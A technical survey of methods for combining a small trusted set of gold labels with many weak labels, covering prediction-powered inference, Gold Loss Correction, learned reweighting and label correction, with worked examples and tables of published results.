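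A transfer exponent ρ measures how well the weak and gold labels match. If a predictor's excess error on the weak labels is ε, its excess error on the gold labels is at most of order ε^(1/ρ). As restated in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), the result is that m weak labels count as roughly m^(1/ρ) gold labels when the same predictor is best for both and the labels are about equally noisy. Ignoring constants, the company's 20,000 weak labels would count as 20,000 gold labels at ρ = 1, 141 at ρ = 2 and 27 at ρ = 3. At ρ = 2, matching twice as many gold labels takes four times as many weak labels.

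Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, reach a similar formula for weak labels that lean the right way on every input but lean less where the question is hard. Random flips at an equal rate shrink every lean by the same factor, so each weak label counts as a fixed fraction of a gold one. If the lean shrinks faster near the boundary between classes, each additional weak label adds less than the one before. In a problem with two features and a fairly smooth boundary, where the weak lean falls as the square of the true lean, the exponent on the number of weak labels is 2/3, and 20,000 weak labels count as about 740 gold ones. Neither formula has an error floor, because both assume that enough weak labels would lead to the right predictor. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that when this assumption fails, a fixed term returns, equal to the excess error of the best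 predictor for the weak labels.

Their main result is that, up to constant factors, no method beats knowing which source is better and using only that one. This agrees with the simple model, where combining the two sources at most halves the risk.

The difficult part is knowing which source is better. A developer can train a model on each source and compare the two on held-back gold labels, but a comparison on n labels cannot resolve differences much smaller than 1/√n. With 100 held-back complaints and an accuracy near 80 percent, the standard error is 4 points. Hanneke and Kpotufe propose keeping the weak-only model unless its error on the gold labels exceeds the gold-only model's by more than chance would explain. In theory this rule does nearly as well as the better source in every case, but a developer could not use it without further work because its threshold contains an unspecified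 constant.

Combining weak and gold labels sometimes works much better than using either alone. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) shows that this happens when several predictors fit the weak data equally well but only some of them fit the gold data. In the paper's example, one predictor recognizes the object in an image and another relies on the color of the background. If the background always matches the object in the weak data, no amount of weak data can distinguish the two. If the good predictor is always right and the bad one is wrong on a quarter of gold examples, 16 gold labels are enough to rule out the bad one with 99 percent probability. The weak data then make the remaining predictor more precise than 16 gold labels alone could.

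Such gains cannot occur when both the loss and the set of predictors are convex, as in linear regression. There, the best method again improves on the better source alone by at most a constant factor. Neural networks don't meet this convexity condition, so the simple model may understate what a few gold labels can add to a large weak set. The 2024 paper also proves that fine-tuning on weak data and then on gold data is near-optimal in the convex-type cases if the two sources share a best predictor, and can fail otherwise.

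Robinson and colleagues found large gains in practice with their feature-learning method, which never uses the weak supervisor's mistakes as targets for the final predictor. In one experiment, they used the predictions of a network with 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 as weak labels, so the errors depended on the image. With n gold labels alone, test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.46). When the number of weak labels grew with the square of n, it fell in proportion to n^(−0.97). Halving the error then took about twice as many gold labels instead of 4.5 times as many, but also about four times as many weak ones. With random errors at a similar rate, weak labels improved the rate from n^(−0.45) to n^(−0.81), so the systematic errors were no more harmful than random ones.

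Their theorem measures error against the best predictor that uses features from the weak task. If those features don't distinguish double charges for parcels from late parcels, gold labels in the second stage cannot separate them, and the theorem's error measure excludes the resulting loss. In this theory, the fast rate also requires more weak labels when they are numerical than when they are categories, on the order of n⁴ instead of n² for n gold labels. With 100 gold labels, that is on the order of 100 million numerical weak labels.

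### Corrections that stay unbiased

Every method so far can go wrong if the weak labels are bad in an unexpected way, but prediction-powered inference removes this risk. Suppose the company wants to know what share of its complaints concern billing. The weak supervisor marks 30 percent of the 20,000 complaints as billing. On the 100 gold complaints it marks 33, but the expert marks only 24. The supervisor therefore overstates the share by 9 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 30 − 9 = 21 percent. This estimate is right on average whatever errors the supervisor makes, provided the gold complaints are a random sample.

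The supervisor's mistakes still add scatter to the correction. *PPI++* (2023) therefore introduces a tuning factor λ and applies the idea to any training loss:

gold loss on the gold examples + λ × (weak loss on the other examples − weak loss on the gold examples)

The two weak terms have the same expected value, so they cancel on average for any λ. Setting λ = 0 gives gold-only training, and λ = 1 gives the original method. For the billing share, λ = 0.8 gives an estimate of 24 + 0.8 × (30 − 33) = 21.6 percent.

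With the best λ, the variance of the estimate relative to gold labels alone is 1 − (1 − π)r², as *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) shows. Here π is the share of examples with gold labels and r is the correlation between weak and gold labels. With unlimited weak labels π is zero, and n gold labels act like

n/(1 − r²)

For two equally common classes with symmetric errors, r is 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate.

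| Weak-label accuracy | r | Multiplier 1/(1 − r²) | 100 gold labels act like | Value of 20,000 weak labels if errors are random at a known rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 119 | 3,200 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.6 | 156 | 7,200 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.8 | 278 | 12,800 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.3 | 526 | 16,200 |

*Gold-label equivalents for estimating the share of one class, calculated from the formulas in this section and the previous one.*

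The last two columns describe the same weak labels. A developer who knows that the errors are random at a known rate can use 20,000 labels of 90 percent accuracy in place of 12,800 gold ones. Assuming nothing about the errors protects against systematic ones, but the weak labels are then worth only 178 more gold labels. Under the random-error assumption, enough weak labels reduce the error to zero, but under unbiased correction it still depends on n, because only the gold labels can be used to measure how far off the weak ones are.

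Optimal weighting is equivalent to adding a fixed number of gold labels, n*, whereas this correction is equivalent to multiplying the number the developer has. If n* is 200 and the multiplier is 2.8, correction is better when the developer has more than about 110 gold labels.

Like α, the ideal λ has to be estimated from gold labels. *FAB-PPI* (2025) gives the usual estimate, which is the covariance of weak and gold labels on the gold examples, divided by the product of the variance of the weak labels on all examples and 1 + n/N, where N is the number of examples without gold labels. With 20 gold labels and a true correlation of 0.4, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.19. The guarantee that a tuned λ never does worse than gold labels alone therefore holds only for large samples.

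Without tuning (λ = 1), weak labels that are 70 percent accurate make the variance 20 percent higher than with gold labels alone. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for buying labels when the untuned estimator is used to measure the average quality of a model's outputs. For a balanced yes-or-no rating, with gold labels at $1 and weak ones at $0.10, weak ratings are worth buying only if they are more than about 77 percent accurate. If they are 90 percent accurate, an expert rates about a quarter of the examples under this rule.

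### From estimating a share to training a classifier

*Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023) applies the same correction to training a model. Ordinary self-training fills in the missing labels with a teacher model's predictions and averages the loss over everything. This is the same as using the teacher's labels on all 20,100 complaints, then replacing 100 of them with the expert's labels and weighting each replacement 1/20,100. The doubly robust version weights each replacement 1/100. Unlike ordinary self-training, it makes the true parameters a local minimum of the expected loss even if the teacher's labels are wrong.

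The protection against bias therefore carries over to classifiers, but the multiplier generally does not. When estimating the billing share, much of the gain comes from learning how common each type of complaint is, which can be estimated well from 20,000 complaints. A classifier has to give the right answer for each type, which doesn't require knowing how common the type is.

Suppose the weak supervisor is a keyword rule, which gives identical complaints identical labels. Its labels then cannot be correlated with any variation in the expert's answers to identical complaints. If the classifier is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, the relevant correlation is therefore zero, so the best λ is zero and the weak labels add nothing in large samples. They help in large samples only if they contain information about an example that the strong model's input lacks, or if the classifier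 is too simple to fit the true probabilities.

When weak labels err by random flips, each one carries information about its own example's gold label. If k weak labels are worth one gold label, r² within a group is 1/k, and the multiplier is k/(k − 1). With 90 percent accurate weak labels, the multiplier is 2.8 in an evenly split group but only 1.07 where experts agree 99 percent of the time, so tasks with clear answers gain least from unbiased correction.

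One hundred labels is a small sample for fine-tuning a large model, so weak labels may still help by bringing the model near a good solution. Weak-then-gold training also gets this help, and it has some bias but less variance. Unbiased correction has another problem with neural networks because it subtracts the weak loss on the gold examples. A network that memorizes the gold examples can make this loss arbitrarily large wherever the weak label is wrong, which drives the total loss toward minus infinity. The developer has to stop training early or cap the loss, and either step gives up the exact guarantee.

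## Loss correction in experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

In theory, a corruption matrix can correct for random errors in weak labels, and a small trusted set is enough to estimate it. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on neural networks in 2018. Because they added the errors themselves, they could vary the type of error, its severity and the share of trusted labels one at a time.

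### How Gold Loss Correction works

Gold Loss Correction (GLC) trains two networks, the first on the company's 20,000 weak labels. The first network's average predictions on the gold complaints of each class form that class's row in the corruption matrix. For example, if the gold billing complaints get an average probability of 0.7 for "billing" and 0.3 for "delivery", the billing row contains those two numbers.

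The company then trains a new network on both sets. Gold complaints get the ordinary loss. For a weakly labeled complaint, the new network's class probabilities s first pass through the estimated matrix C, which turns them into a predicted probability for each weak label j:

Σᵢ sᵢ Cᵢⱼ

The loss is the negative logarithm of this value for the recorded label. After training, the company drops the matrix and uses the network's own probabilities.

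Suppose there are only two categories, the billing row is (0.7, 0.3) and the delivery row is (0.1, 0.9). The new network gives a complaint a 0.9 probability of being about billing, but the complaint's weak label is "delivery". The predicted probability of that weak label is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the corrected loss is 1.0. The ordinary loss would be 2.3. If the network became certain that the complaint was about billing, the corrected loss would rise only to 1.2, while the ordinary loss would grow without limit and push the network to memorize the wrong label.

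### Why the matrix needs gold labels

GLC's loss is based on the forward correction in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016). The paper also tested a backward correction, which multiplies the loss by the inverse of the corruption matrix and extends the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues to many classes. Forward correction usually did better. On CIFAR-10, with 60 percent of the labels in some classes flipped to a similar class and the true matrix known, a small network reached 84.5 percent accuracy with forward correction, 75.2 percent with backward correction and 57.6 percent with none. Patrini and colleagues suspect that inverting the matrix causes numerical problems or makes the loss harder to optimize.

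They also estimated the matrix without gold labels. For each class, they found the image that the first network assigned to it most confidently, assumed the assignment was correct, and used the network's predicted probabilities for that image as a row of the matrix. On CIFAR-100, with 60 percent of each class's labels changed to a neighboring class, forward correction with the true matrix reached 68.4 percent accuracy, almost as high as with no corrupted labels. With the estimated matrix it reached 15.9 percent, slightly worse than no correction. When most of a class's labels are wrong in the same way, the image that the network assigns to a class most confidently probably belongs to another class. Gold examples avoid this problem because their true classes are known.

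### The planted errors and the scores

The 2018 experiments used images of digits (MNIST) and objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), film reviews (SST and IMDB), and tweets with words tagged by part of speech. Hendrycks and colleagues corrupted the labels in three ways. Uniform errors replace a share of the labels with classes drawn at random. Flip errors move a share of each class's labels to one particular other class. Hierarchical errors, used only on CIFAR-100, replace a share of the labels with classes drawn at random from the same group of similar classes, so "bed" can become "couch" but not "beaver".

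For each kind of corruption, they trained networks at eleven strengths from 0 to 1, plotted test error against strength, and reported the area under the curve, which is roughly the average error over all strengths.

The score gives a lot of weight to extreme corruption. Above a flip strength of 0.5, most labels of a class are wrong, so an uncorrected network learns the wrong answer. Its error is fairly low at weak strengths and very high at strong ones, which puts its score near 50 on almost any dataset. A matrix can still recover the true labels at strength 1, where every label is wrong in a predictable way. Few real weak supervisors make errors like these, so the uniform columns below are the better guide.

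| Dataset | Gold labels | Gold-only | Uniform: no correction | Uniform: GLC | Flip: no correction | Flip: GLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12,500 (25%) | 17.4 | 32.7 | 6.4 | 52.7 | 6.1 |
| | 5,000 (10%) | 31.3 | 31.9 | 6.9 | 53.2 | 6.2 |
| | 2,500 (5%) | 39.6 | 31.9 | 9.0 | 53.3 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12,500 (25%) | 52.2 | 45.4 | 27.3 | 59.6 | 24.7 |
| | 5,000 (10%) | 67.3 | 48.4 | 33.9 | 61.9 | 25.8 |
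| | 2,500 (5%) | 82.4 | 48.8 | 42.4 | 62.1 | 27.1 |
| SST reviews | 1,946 (25%) | 26.1 | 26.5 | 21.7 | 48.7 | 21.7 |
| | 778 (10%) | 35.2 | 27.2 | 23.5 | 49.9 | 23.5 |
| | 389 (5%) | 45.4 | 27.5 | 24.2 | 50.2 | 24.9 |
| Twitter | 332 tweets (25%) | 16.3 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 43.0 | 12.8 |
| | 133 tweets (10%) | 23.6 | 33.5 | 22.3 | 53.8 | 12.9 |
| | 66 tweets (5%) | 35.9 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 56.2 | 15.8 |

*Area under the test-error curve in percent, from Hendrycks and colleagues; lower is better. The uncorrected network trains on the weak and gold labels together.*

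GLC has the lowest (best) score in every row, and its score worsens much less than that of gold-only training as the trusted set shrinks. On CIFAR-10 with uniform errors, cutting the gold images from 12,500 to 2,500 raises GLC's score from 6.4 to 9.0 and that of gold-only training from 17.4 to 39.6. Results are similar with hierarchical errors, where the scores with 2,500 gold images are 34.8 for GLC, 50.9 for uncorrected training and 82.4 for gold-only training.

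How much the gold labels contribute to this depends on the type of error. With uniform errors and 2,500 gold images on CIFAR-10, forward correction with a matrix estimated without gold labels scored 9.1 and GLC scored 9.0. With flip errors, forward correction scored 38.6 and GLC scored 6.6. When errors are uniform, the correct class remains the most likely prediction even without a matrix, so mistakes in a matrix estimated without gold labels matter less.

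Correcting with a bad matrix can be worse than not correcting. On Twitter with uniform errors and 66 gold tweets, the score was 37.1 without correction and 51.7 with a matrix estimated without gold labels (lower is better). Hendrycks and colleagues also tried building the matrix from the first network's most likely label for each gold example instead of its probabilities. On CIFAR-100 with uniform errors and 2,500 gold images, this scored 53.6, compared with 48.8 for uncorrected training and 42.4 for GLC.

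### Where correction adds little

On Twitter with uniform errors and a quarter of the tweets trusted, GLC scores 15.5 and gold-only training 16.3, so the weak labels and the correction together improve the score by less than a point. Twitter is also the only dataset in the table on which the networks started from pretrained word vectors, which would help gold-only training most. It differs from the other datasets in size and task too, so the comparison with them is only suggestive.

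The clearest case of harm is on house-number images (SVHN), in the paper's supplement. With uniform errors and 1 percent of the images trusted, GLC scores 28.1 and uncorrected training 25.5 (lower is better). GLC scores 24.4 with 0.1 percent trusted and 2.8 with 5 percent. Ten times as many gold labels should not make the matrix worse, so an unstable training run is a likelier cause than the correction. Gold-only training scores about 80 at both 0.1 and 1 percent, which is what a network would get by always answering with the most common digit. It had learned nothing, so beating it is little evidence that GLC works.

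To measure how much GLC loses by estimating the matrix, Hendrycks and colleagues gave it the true one. On CIFAR-100 with flip errors and 5 percent of labels trusted, this improved the score by only 0.96 points, averaged over five runs. The matrix has 9,900 free entries, but an estimate from 25 trusted images per class worked nearly as well as the true one. Flip errors are an easy case, though, because each row has only two nonzero entries. Raising the trusted share from 5 to 25 percent improves GLC's score on this task by 2.4 points. A better matrix can account for only about one of those points, and the rest probably comes from training on more trusted images.

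### Labels from a weak classifier

Planted errors are random, so for a more realistic test, Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on correctly labeled CIFAR images for only ten epochs and used them to produce the weak labels. These labels were correct for 40 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 7 percent of CIFAR-100 images. The scores below are ordinary test errors, since there is only one level of corruption.

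| Dataset | Gold images | Gold-only | No correction | GLC | Gain from adding weak labels | Further gain from GLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 (1%) | 62.9 | 28.3 | 26.9 | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| | 2,500 (5%) | 39.6 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 12.5 | 5.2 |
| | 5,000 (10%) | 31.3 | 25.9 | 19.2 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 (5%) | 82.4 | 71.1 | 68.7 | 11.3 | 2.4 |
| | 5,000 (10%) | 67.3 | 66.0 | 56.6 | 1.3 | 9.4 |
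| | 12,500 (25%) | 52.2 | 56.9 | 40.8 | −4.7 | 16.1 |

*Test error in percent, from Hendrycks and colleagues. The last two columns are differences between the others, in points.*

With 500 gold images on CIFAR-10, GLC beats gold-only training by 36 points, and nearly all of that gain comes from the weak labels. Training on all the labels without the correction matrix does only 1.4 points worse than GLC. The correction contributes more as gold labels become more plentiful, which is the reverse of the usual argument for GLC. On CIFAR-100 with 12,500 gold images, adding uncorrected weak labels does worse than gold-only training, while GLC does 11 points better.

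Correction probably does so little with 500 gold images because a weak classifier's mistakes depend on the image, while the matrix holds only one set of error rates per class. Too few gold images is a less likely cause, since fifty per class should be enough for a usable matrix. On CIFAR-10 with 5 percent trusted labels, GLC removed 72 percent of the uncorrected score when the errors were uniform and 19 percent of the uncorrected error when a weak classifier supplied the labels.

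Part of the growing gain comes from using the gold images as training data. Hendrycks and colleagues ran a variant of GLC that kept the ordinary loss on gold images but used the matrix estimated without gold labels. With 5,000 gold images on CIFAR-10, the variant's error was 22.9 percent, about 3 points lower than that of uncorrected training. GLC's error was 6.7 points lower than that of uncorrected training, so the gold-based matrix accounted for roughly the other half of the gain.

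The weak classifier's labels were also easier to learn from than a real weak supervisor's would be. Hendrycks and colleagues drew each image's label at random from the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of using its top choice. They first flattened the probabilities with a temperature of 5, which raises each one to the power 1/5 and rescales the results to sum to 1. A classifier that is 99 percent sure of the right class out of ten then gives that label only 30 percent of the time and each wrong label about 8 percent of the time. Most of the labels are wrong, but over many similar images the right class is still by far the most common label. This explains how uncorrected training on labels that were 60 percent wrong could reach an error of 28 percent. A small model that labels each input with its top choice makes fewer errors, but repeats them on similar inputs.

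### What the 2018 design cannot show

Most of the networks started from random weights, so they needed far more examples than pretrained models do. This hurts gold-only training most, because it has the least data. With 389 gold reviews on SST, it scores 45.4, when a coin toss would score 50.

The paper also doesn't include a baseline that fine-tunes the uncorrected network on the gold labels. In the weak-classifier test, doing this with the 500 gold images might have matched GLC.

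*Importance Reweighting for Biquality Learning* (2020) says that a correction should beat training on the weak labels alone, training on both sets without correction and, if the weak labels carry useful information, training on the trusted set alone. At the very least, it should do no worse than training on the trusted set alone. The 2018 paper did not compare its correction with training on the weak labels alone, and for most of its networks, training on the trusted set alone was easy to beat.

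### Pretrained image networks

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) repeated the uniform-error experiment with networks pretrained on small ImageNet pictures. Pretraining helped every method. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the error score from 28.7 to 15.9 without correction and from 14.0 to 7.2 for GLC with 5 percent trusted labels. GLC's advantage over no correction shrank from 14.7 points to 8.7, though it still removed about half the error. GLC with 5 percent trusted labels and pretraining also beat GLC with 10 percent and no pretraining, which scored 11.5. With pretraining, Forward correction without gold labels was only 0.2 points better than no correction on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 points worse on CIFAR-100. The table has no gold-only column, so it shows that correction still helps after pretraining but not whether the weak labels were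 needed.

Clothing1M, which allows a fuller comparison, has a million product photos with labels taken from the surrounding web text, about 62 percent correct, and 50,000 photos with gold labels. Patrini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet in several ways, and *Deep Self-Learning From Noisy Labels* (2019) adds the missing result for training on the weak labels and then on the gold labels.

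| Training of the ResNet-50 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak-only | 68.94% |
| Weak labels with forward correction | 69.84% |
| Gold-only | 75.19% |
| Weak-then-gold | 80.27% |
| Forward correction, then gold | 80.38% |

*Clothing1M, 14 classes, 50,000 gold images where a method uses them for training.*

The weak labels add 5 points of accuracy here. The correction adds 0.11 points, or 11 of the 10,000 test images, when fine-tuning on the gold images follows. Patrini and colleagues used the gold images to compute the matrix and found that forward correction helped, but for lack of time they fine-tuned only the corrected network on the gold images. The results in their paper alone therefore do not separate the effect of the correction from that of the weak labels.

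Two papers report quite different results for GLC on Clothing1M. Hendrycks and colleagues reached 80.67 percent with GLC and 79.03 with forward correction, using a ResNeXt-50 and the same procedure for both. *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning* (Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais, 2019) reports 73.69 percent for GLC with a ResNet-50, a somewhat different network. That is lower than Patrini and colleagues' gold-only result. Differences in training explain more of this spread than differences between corrections do, and comparisons across papers can't settle a gap of a point or two. The 50,000 gold labels also amount to more than 3,500 per class, so we can learn little from Clothing1M about very small trusted sets. Hendrycks and colleagues shrank the trusted set on this dataset, but they compared GLC only with a distillation method, which trails GLC most when gold labels are few.

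### Pretrained language models

Zheng and colleagues also used GLC to train BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, with 100 gold labels per class and weak labels containing planted errors. On AGNews, with 400 gold labels in total, GLC's accuracy averaged 83.9 percent over all error levels. They did not test training on the gold labels alone because earlier work had shown GLC to be consistently better. That work had mostly used networks trained from scratch, so a BERT user can't tell from these results whether adding the weak labels helps.

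Loss correction has less room to improve BERT when label errors are random. In *Task-Adaptive Pre-Training for Boosting Learning With Noisy Labels* (2022), BERT's performance on AGNews fell by less than 5 percent with 60 percent uniform label errors. The same experiments added a matrix of the true error rates to BERT's output, so estimation error played no part, but noise-handling methods gave limited and sometimes inconsistent gains. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) reports that the best noise-handling method beat plain BERT by less than 4 points with planted errors. Errors in labels from hand-written rules lowered performance by up to 35 percent on Hausa, but the best method's margin over plain BERT with such labels was under 1.5 points on Hausa and Yorùbá.

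*Transfer Learning and Distant Supervision for Multilingual Transformer Models* (Hedderich, Adelani and colleagues, 2020) measures how pretrained text models perform with different numbers of gold sentences, with and without weak labels. The models marked names in African-language news, and the weak labels came from name lists and date rules. On Yorùbá, 100 gold sentences plus weak labels and a confusion-matrix correction did about as well as 400 gold sentences alone. At the measured speed of a minute per sentence, labeling the other 300 would have taken one annotator five hours. With more gold sentences, the weak labels stopped helping and could reduce performance. Hedderich and colleagues note that a matrix estimated from very few gold labels is flawed, and they smoothed theirs to compensate.

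In *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), weak labels helped BERT when it had 1,000 or 2,000 gold labels, but made it worse once gold-only training scored higher than the rules that produced the weak labels. A developer can check for this just by scoring the source of the weak labels and the gold-only model on the same held-back gold labels.

### Newer work on the correction itself

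More recent papers have found problems with the loss as well as the matrix. *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (2026) cites results in which forward-corrected networks get worse late in training, even with the exact matrix, because they start to fit the wrong labels. The corrected loss has the right minimum with unlimited data, but a large network trained on a finite set can still memorize individual labels. Gold labels may therefore be more useful for early stopping than for estimating the matrix.

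Leaving the gold examples out of the final training can also hurt performance. *A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks* (2025) used a classifier trained on clean aerial and satellite data to estimate the matrices, then trained the final network on the weak labels alone. When the method used a noise-robust loss, it did worse than ordinary training. Hendrycks and colleagues had attributed most of GLC's gain to the matrix, so how much the gold examples help in final training seems to depend on the loss and the data.

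*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) found that the accuracy of labels from Llama-3-70b, a large language model released in 2024, varied more from class to class than the accuracy of labels with planted errors at a similar overall rate. A matrix can represent these differences, but a developer who assumes one error rate for all classes will miss them. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* that existing estimators are unreliable because they depend on a network's predicted probabilities, which GLC uses to fill its matrix.

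Li, Wang and Sugiyama (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Classification with Pre-Trained Models*, found that existing losses for weakly supervised training reduced the performance of pretrained vision transformers when applied without changes. They attribute this to severe overfitting and degraded pretrained features, and propose training two classification heads that pass each other the more reliable labels.

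## Reweighting and relabeling as the trusted set shrinks

A corruption matrix uses the same error rates for every example of a class. If the company's weak supervisor mislabels mainly the billing complaints that mention a parcel, the matrix averages those mistakes over all billing complaints. Reweighting and relabeling treat each example separately, so in principle they can correct errors that depend on the input. But they still rely on the trusted set to tell which weak labels are wrong, and judging 20,000 labels individually takes more evidence than estimating 20 error rates.

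### Weighting examples by their effect on the gold loss

The 2018 method of Ren and colleagues gives a weak label influence only if learning from it would also lower the loss on gold labels. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of weakly labeled examples and a batch of gold ones.
2. Set up a trial update of the model on the weak batch, with a separate weight for each example.
3. Calculate how the gold loss after the trial update would change if each weight rose slightly.
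4. Give a weight of zero to every example that would raise the gold loss, scale the other weights to sum to 1, and make the real update with them.

The third part is to calculate each weak example's weight from its gradient, the direction in which the example would move the model's parameters. The weight is proportional to the dot product of that direction with the average direction of the gold batch, with negative products set to zero. Suppose the model has two parameters and the gold batch would move them by (1, 2). Three weak complaints would move them by (2, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −2). The dot products are 4, 1 and −3, so the weights, scaled to sum to 1, are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The full procedure makes training take about three times as long.

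A weak complaint gets a large weight when it resembles some gold complaints and its label pushes the model the same way as theirs. If no gold complaint mentions both a parcel and a double charge, the gold loss gives almost no information about the weak supervisor's mistakes on that kind of complaint. So the method can correct a systematic error only if the trusted set contains the kind of complaint where the error occurs.

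*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaced the separate weights with a small network that takes the model's current loss on an example and returns a weight between 0 and 1. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units, or about 300 parameters, and is trained on the gold labels through the same kind of trial update. On images with planted errors, the learned weight fell as the loss rose, because wrongly labeled examples tend to have large losses. On Clothing1M, whose labels come from web text, the weight first rose with the loss and then fell, so moderately difficult photos counted most. The weights also fluctuated less during training than those of Ren and colleagues. The drawback is that two examples with the same loss get the same weight, even if one is a difficult complaint with a correct label and the other is mislabeled.

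### Reweighting with 10 to 100 gold labels per class

Ren and colleagues tested their method on images with 40 percent of the labels deliberately made wrong, and compared it with gold-only and weak-then-gold training. Some tests used uniform errors. In others, all the wrong labels went to a single background class, as when annotators overlook an object and mark the image as background.

| Task | Gold images | Weak-only | Gold-only | Weak-then-gold | Learned reweighting |
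|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 1,000 | 68.0 | 46.6 | 78.7 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 1,000 | 50.7 | 9.9 | 54.5 | 61.3 |
| CIFAR-10, background | 100 | 59.5 | 15.9 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-100, background | 1,000 | 37.8 | 8.1 | 55.2 | 59.3 |

*Test accuracy in percent, from Ren and colleagues. In the background rows, weak-then-gold training stops the weak stage early.*

Gold-only training fails because these networks start from random initialization. Weak-then-gold training is a better baseline, and reweighting beats it by 1.5 to 8 points. The largest margin, on CIFAR-10 with uniform errors, shrinks a lot against a control that Ren and colleagues ran. They gave the weak examples random weights, which requires no gold labels, and then fine-tuned on the gold images. This reached 86.6 percent, against 86.9 for learned weights. Random weights probably work because they stop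 the network from memorizing individual labels. On CIFAR-100 with uniform errors, learned weights beat the same control by about 3 points.

Ren and colleagues also varied the size of the trusted set on CIFAR-10 with background errors. Reweighting scored about 2 points lower with only 15 gold images than with larger trusted sets, and it stopped improving above 100 images. Weak-then-gold training did much worse with 15 images but caught up at around 1,000, or 100 per class. They concluded that the gold images act more like a regularizer than like training data, and suggested adding fine-tuning when the trusted set is larger. A developer who uses a few hundred gold labels only for weights therefore gains little from those beyond the first 100.

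Shu, Xie and colleagues used 1,000 gold images in all their experiments with planted errors. Reweighting did better when the errors were uniform, and the corruption matrix did better when labels flipped to similar classes.

| CIFAR-100 | Weak-only | Weak-then-gold | Ren and colleagues | GLC | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 80.0 | 80.9 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 78.8 |
| 40% uniform errors | 51.1 | 52.5 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 67.7 |
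| 60% uniform errors | 30.9 | 38.2 | 48.2 | 50.8 | 58.8 |
| 40% flips to similar classes | 43.0 | 46.4 | 51.0 | 62.2 | 58.6 |

*Test accuracy in percent with 10 gold images per class, from Shu, Xie and colleagues. The last row uses a smaller network than the others.*

In the first row, where the labels were already correct, the 2018 reweighting method lost 7 points because it still throws out every example whose gradient opposes that of the current gold batch. Meta-Weight-Net lost only about 1 point. A company that doesn't know how accurate its weak labels are should check them against some gold labels before using either method.

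Shu, Xie and colleagues also trained a network on the 1,000 gold images alone. They left the result out of their tables because it was clearly worse, as expected without pretraining.

*Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) uses no gold labels. It guides relabeling with a validation set of weakly labeled images and combines this with semi-supervised learning of image features. The paper reports 95.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80 percent uniform errors, well above what the 2018 and 2019 methods reached with 60 percent errors and 1,000 gold images. The approach suits uniform errors but is riskier with patterned ones, since weak validation labels did not help Zhu and colleagues choose settings.

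### Relabeling and the limits of the teacher

Distillation is the simplest form of relabeling. In the version that Hendrycks and colleagues compared with GLC, the developer trains a first network, the teacher, on the trusted set alone. The teacher then predicts class probabilities for every weakly labeled example. A second network, the student, trains on a blend of the two:

target = λ × weak label + (1 − λ) × teacher's probabilities

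The weight λ determines when the teacher can change a weak label's class. The blend favors another class only if the teacher's probability for that class exceeds its probability for the weak label's class by more than λ/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.3, the gap has to exceed 0.43. With λ = 0.5 or more, the teacher can soften a weak label but can't change which class the blend favors.

The teacher is trained only on gold labels, so distillation inherits the weaknesses of gold-only training. In the invented figures for the complaints case, gold-only training with 20 labels is 56 percent accurate, while the weak labels are about 80 percent accurate. Replacing the weak labels with the teacher's would more than double the number of mistakes. Replacement improves the labels only once the teacher is more accurate than the weak supervisor, which in this example takes between 100 and 200 gold labels. By then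 the company could use the teacher itself. The student can still be more accurate than the teacher because it learns from 20,000 complaints instead of 200, but that benefit comes from the complaints, not their weak labels.

A poor teacher can still be useful for reweighting. Suppose there are two categories, the weak labels are 80 percent accurate, the teacher is 70 percent accurate, and their errors are independent. The two agree on 62 percent of complaints, and about 90 percent of those labels are correct. Where they disagree, the weak label is still right 63 percent of the time. Replacing the weak labels with the teacher's would make them less accurate, but giving less weight to the complaints where the two disagree would help. This depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the teacher and the weak supervisor both mislabel parcel complaints, they will agree on wrong labels, and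 the company will give those labels the most weight.

### Learning to relabel through the gold loss

Meta Label Correction (MLC), from Zheng and colleagues, trains a label-correction network through its effect on the main model, rather than directly on the gold labels. The network takes an example's weak label and the main model's features for that example, and outputs a probability for each class. The main model makes a trial update on these corrected labels, and MLC then adjusts the correction network to reduce the main model's gold loss after that update. The procedure resembles learned reweighting, but it can move an example to another class, whereas reweighting can only change how much the example counts.

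Zheng and colleagues found that looking several updates ahead helped when more than 60 percent of the labels were corrupted, and used five steps in their main experiments. They also split each gold batch in two, using one half to measure the loss and adding the other half to the training data.

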